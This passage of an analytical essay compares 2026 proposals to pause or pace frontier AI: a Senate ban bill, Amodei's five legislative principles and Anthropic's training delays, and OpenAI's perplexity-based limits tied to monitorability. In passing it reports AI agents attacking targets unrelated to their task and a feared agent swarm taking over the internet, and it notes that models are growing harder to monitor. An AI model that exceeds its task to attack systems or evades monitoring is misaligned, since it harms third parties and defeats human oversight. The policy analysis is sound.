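The ban would be permanent. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the department had written safety rules and set up a model review process. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. A company that broke these rules would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. A person who broke them could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls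 to stop anyone from building superintelligence abroad.

The bill keeps almost all of the demand to stop development and adds a cabinet department, a board of expert advisers, review procedures and criminal penalties. This weakens one expectation drawn from Weber, that people who create offices to act on a warning will tend to drop the parts that would end development. A ban can also require a large staff if the state has to keep looking for violations.

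Some employees of the leading laboratories endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". According to the Los Angeles Times report, the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), but President Trump opposes strict regulation and could veto the bill if it passed.

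### Amodei's case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pausing or slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023 because developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models about how training goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the danger.

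This is a reasonable answer to anyone who wanted a pause mainly for alignment research. It is a weaker answer to the signatories of the March 2023 letter, who also wanted time to write shared protocols and set up regulators. Neither task required experiments on a more capable model, and the United States still has no federal regulator for frontier AI.

Amodei had two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because developers were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions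 of dollars in damage. Anthropic had classed damage on that scale as catastrophic in its 2023 policy.

He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, that companies and governments in democracies agree on common standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He added that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

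In June, Anthropic had come closer to endorsing a pause. Marina Favaro, its head of internal research, and Jack Clark, its head of policy, argued for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or at least slow frontier development, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Scientific American noted that the call came days after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and that sceptics saw such announcements as business strategy.

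### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation. They would apply only to frontier companies, and Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology publication, describes them as follows:

1. Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would report serious incidents.
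2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, much as banks admit supervisors.
4. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to improve future frontier models, though it could use it for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
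5. Regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety.

The power to block training goes beyond any law now in force in Europe or the three American states. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Under his proposal, companies that comply with the new rules would still be liable for harm they cause, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

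The fifth principle depends on thresholds that do not exist yet. Amodei gave no values and suggested that an agency such as CAISSI, the American testing centre, should set them. CAISSI would need a much broader mandate and far more than its present $10 million a year before it could decide when a company must stop training. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to Anthropic, relays a different objection. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

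### Anthropic's fourteen days and six weeks

Amodei reported that Anthropic had already taken some steps on its own. The company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving the capabilities of later models. It also postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text.

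Anthropic used the delay to make its model weights harder to steal and to improve alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. It also began assessing major algorithmic advances before using them in training, to check whether they were safe and whether people could still monitor the resulting models.

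Amodei said no incident or suspected incident had caused the delay. Some critics suspected that Anthropic had missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as restraint. Freedom Bunker quotes one such critic, but also reports that Anthropic's share prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month in October to protect the weights from theft. A company has strong legal reasons not to mislead investors in a prospectus, so the disclosure supports Amodei's explanation, but it does not show that Anthropic would otherwise have been ready in November.

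Amodei admitted that the gap between 14 days and the proposed 60 to 90 is large. According to Diario TI, he presented the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

### What a waiting period would add

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström found the 14-day wait so inadequate that he was almost speechless. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposed that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six 14-day waits would then delay that point by 84 days.

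This calculation assumes that each generation needs its predecessor's help, that capabilities research stops during the wait, and that researchers do not build up ideas that they can quickly use afterwards. On the same assumptions, the longer waits would add these delays:

| Generations | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| 3 | 42 days | 180 days | 270 days |
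| 6 | 84 days | 360 days | 540 days |

The real delays would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If that model were half as useful as the new one, each wait would delay them by only half its length, and six generations would add 42 days under the 14-day rule and 270 under the 90-day rule. If a company already spent two weeks testing a model before its researchers could use it, the 14-day rule would add no delay.

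A fixed waiting period, which Amodei compared to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, slows development more as self-improvement gets faster. The totals don't reflect this advantage. If a generation takes 180 days, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 8% and a 90-day wait by 50%. If AI shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same waits would lengthen it by 47% and 300%. On the strict assumptions, a 14-day wait also limits development to about 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait to four.

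METR reported in November that Anthropic's rate of capabilities progress had almost doubled in a year, mostly because of its own AI, although the company withheld much of the evidence (Diario TI, citing TechCrunch). If a doubling shortened a generation from 180 days to 90, a 90-day wait would bring it back to 180, while Anthropic's own wait would bring it only to 104. Even with the longer wait, each generation might still be a bigger improvement than the last.

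Amodei would apply the wait to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might also avoid it by dividing one large advance into several small ones. A regulator would have to prevent this.

### The argument over stopping

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

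Häggström compares frontier AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In September he described Amodei's proposal as slowing from 90 km/h to 50, but after the second essay he thought 85 was more accurate than 50. He wants the driver to stop. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whether or not its competitors do the same. He sides with those who want Anthropic and OpenAI to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, a position known in the debate as SURA.

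Zvi Mowshowitz, on thezvi, supports much of the proposed legislation but finds no argument for Amodei's belief that AI can be built safely. Amodei also does not explain how he would learn that he was wrong early enough to stop. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties joined. That would separate the objection that a pause is impossible from the objection that it is undesirable. Favaro and Clark's call in June makes Anthropic's answer less obvious.

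Competition with China is also a problem for the waiting period. According to Mathur, Amodei puts American models generally 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the law bound only American companies, and each 90-day wait set them back by the full 90 days, that lead would be gone after two to four generations of models. Amodei proposes to block China's purchases of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off its remote access to data centres, and make American models harder to copy. By his reasoning, the United States could wait and keep its lead only if those controls work or China slows down as well. Mowshowitz believes the American lead is larger and the problem less serious.

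A unilateral stop has a similar problem. Leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so if Anthropic stopped and the others continued, it might delay the frontier by only a few months. Häggström's proposal would gain much more time only if Anthropic's example persuaded governments or competitors to follow. He thinks Anthropic would be obliged to try anyway, but someone who thinks its safety research lowers the danger would count the loss of that research against the proposal.

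Other critics doubt that case-by-case regulation can work. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes their warning that companies might continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Mowshowitz has a related worry that, under the principles, a company could write risk assessments that satisfy the law without revealing much. He also says evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because both companies want to protect their intellectual property.

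### OpenAI's shared limits

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on a common limit and promise not to cross it until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Eight days later, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, expanded on this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards each time they passed a further capability threshold. The limits could change as safety techniques and human abilities improved.

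The criteria at the first threshold would focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. One current method uses software to read the reasoning that a model writes out while it works. Pachocki suggests that developers might, for example, have to develop a successor to this method before going further. The new proposal puts people's ability to oversee a model first, whereas OpenAI's own framework in 2025 set no threshold for resistance to shutdown.

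To measure capability, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and estimates a probability for each possible next token. Perplexity measures how well it predicts the tokens that actually follow. If the model gives them probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

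and perplexity is e raised to that number. Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50%. Its log-perplexity is about 0.92 and its perplexity about 2.5, as if it were choosing each time between two and a half equally likely tokens. A lower score means better prediction.

On OpenAI's main test set, taken from its internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further major capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), this range is an extrapolation, not his proposed limit. He has not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

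Comparing laboratories is hard partly because they divide text differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, so the total in the formula's brackets is −90 for both. A model that divides the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.90, and one that divides it into 120 scores 0.75. The two predict the passage equally well, but their scores differ by as much as those of GPT-4 and OpenAI's model that excelled at mathematics. Measuring the loss per character would remove this particular problem.

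Laboratories would still train and test on different data, and a model does better on text that resembles its training data. Outsiders still could not check OpenAI's figures, because the test code is private. If OpenAI published the code, developers could train on it, deliberately or by accident, and improve their scores without making a better model.

Perplexity also does not measure progress after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without improving its score, as Pachocki acknowledges. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same although almost three years separated them. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time. Such a limit has an advantage over a cap on computing power, because it also accounts for better training methods.

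A limit on perplexity could have the exactness of Weber's formal rationality, but nobody yet knows which score would be dangerous. Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores, so a limit chosen today would be a guess about what will appear next.

The questions that section one put to the 2023 texts get these answers from the proposals of 2026:

| | Sanders and Casar | Amodei | OpenAI |
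|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule? | AI that exceeds people in most domains or could disempower humanity | Training or internal use of a frontier model; thresholds still to be set | Capability thresholds still to be set |
| What must follow? | A permanent ban, and a pause on other advanced AI until rules exist | Assessments, tests and a 60 to 90 day wait; regulators may block the model | Proof of sufficient safeguards |
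| Who decides? | A new federal department | Regulators, with thresholds from an agency such as CAISSI | Nobody named |
| Who checks? | The department | Public or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Nobody named |
| What does a breach cost? | Dissolution, or up to 20 years in prison | No figure given; existing liability for harm remains | Nothing stated |
| Who may change the rule? | Congress | The agency may lengthen the wait | Nobody named, though limits may evolve |

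OpenAI's proposal is the most technical of the three and includes the fewest offices. Altman and Brockman concede that interpreting the standards will take judgement, but they do not say who would make those judgements.

### Restraint after the pause rule

In February 2026, before any of these delays, Anthropic removed its general promise to pause. That spring it declined to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of the model's hacking skills. In the autumn it postponed pretraining, and it also delayed internal use of a frontier model, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*, which cites Politico. Amodei describes the company's steps as voluntary.

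The pretraining delay resembles the pause that Anthropic's 2023 policy required when protections for a dangerous model's weights were late, but this time the company's leaders decided what protection was strong enough and when to resume. Some written procedure remained. According to Freedom Bunker, the Responsible Scaling Officer signs a risk assessment before more powerful training runs.

Karnofsky, who led the removal of the pause rule, can point to Anthropic's six-week delay before training as evidence that the company still acted cautiously without the rule. But the delay does not refute Williams and Freund, who had feared that Anthropic would be more likely to release dangerous models once doing so no longer meant breaking a promise. Anthropic chose a delay it could tolerate, and nobody knows whether it would choose one that lasted a year.

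Amodei's promise to stop if he ever concludes that AI cannot be built safely depends on what he and his colleagues believe. He introduces both essays with events from his own life, including his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later. Altman also made a personal appeal, writing that he loved technological acceleration "but I love people more", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

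This authority is personal but mostly not charismatic. Employees carry out a delay because the chief executive runs the company, whether or not they think he has exceptional gifts. Weber expected the head of a bureaucracy to have this kind of freedom. Trust in the chief executive matters more to the public, which cannot order a delay or inspect the reasons for ending one.

Amodei does not think the public should have to rely on that trust. He wrote that nobody should regard self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine. He also has a commercial reason to want a law, because it would make his competitors wait too. His support for rules in general is therefore weak evidence that he would accept a particular one, though his commercial interest does not make the law a bad idea.

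Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, doubts that Anthropic would support the strong bill the essay describes. According to Common Dreams, he says Anthropic's lobbyists have backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Amodei has since promised to make advocating for his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests that someone draft the strong bill, and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports it.
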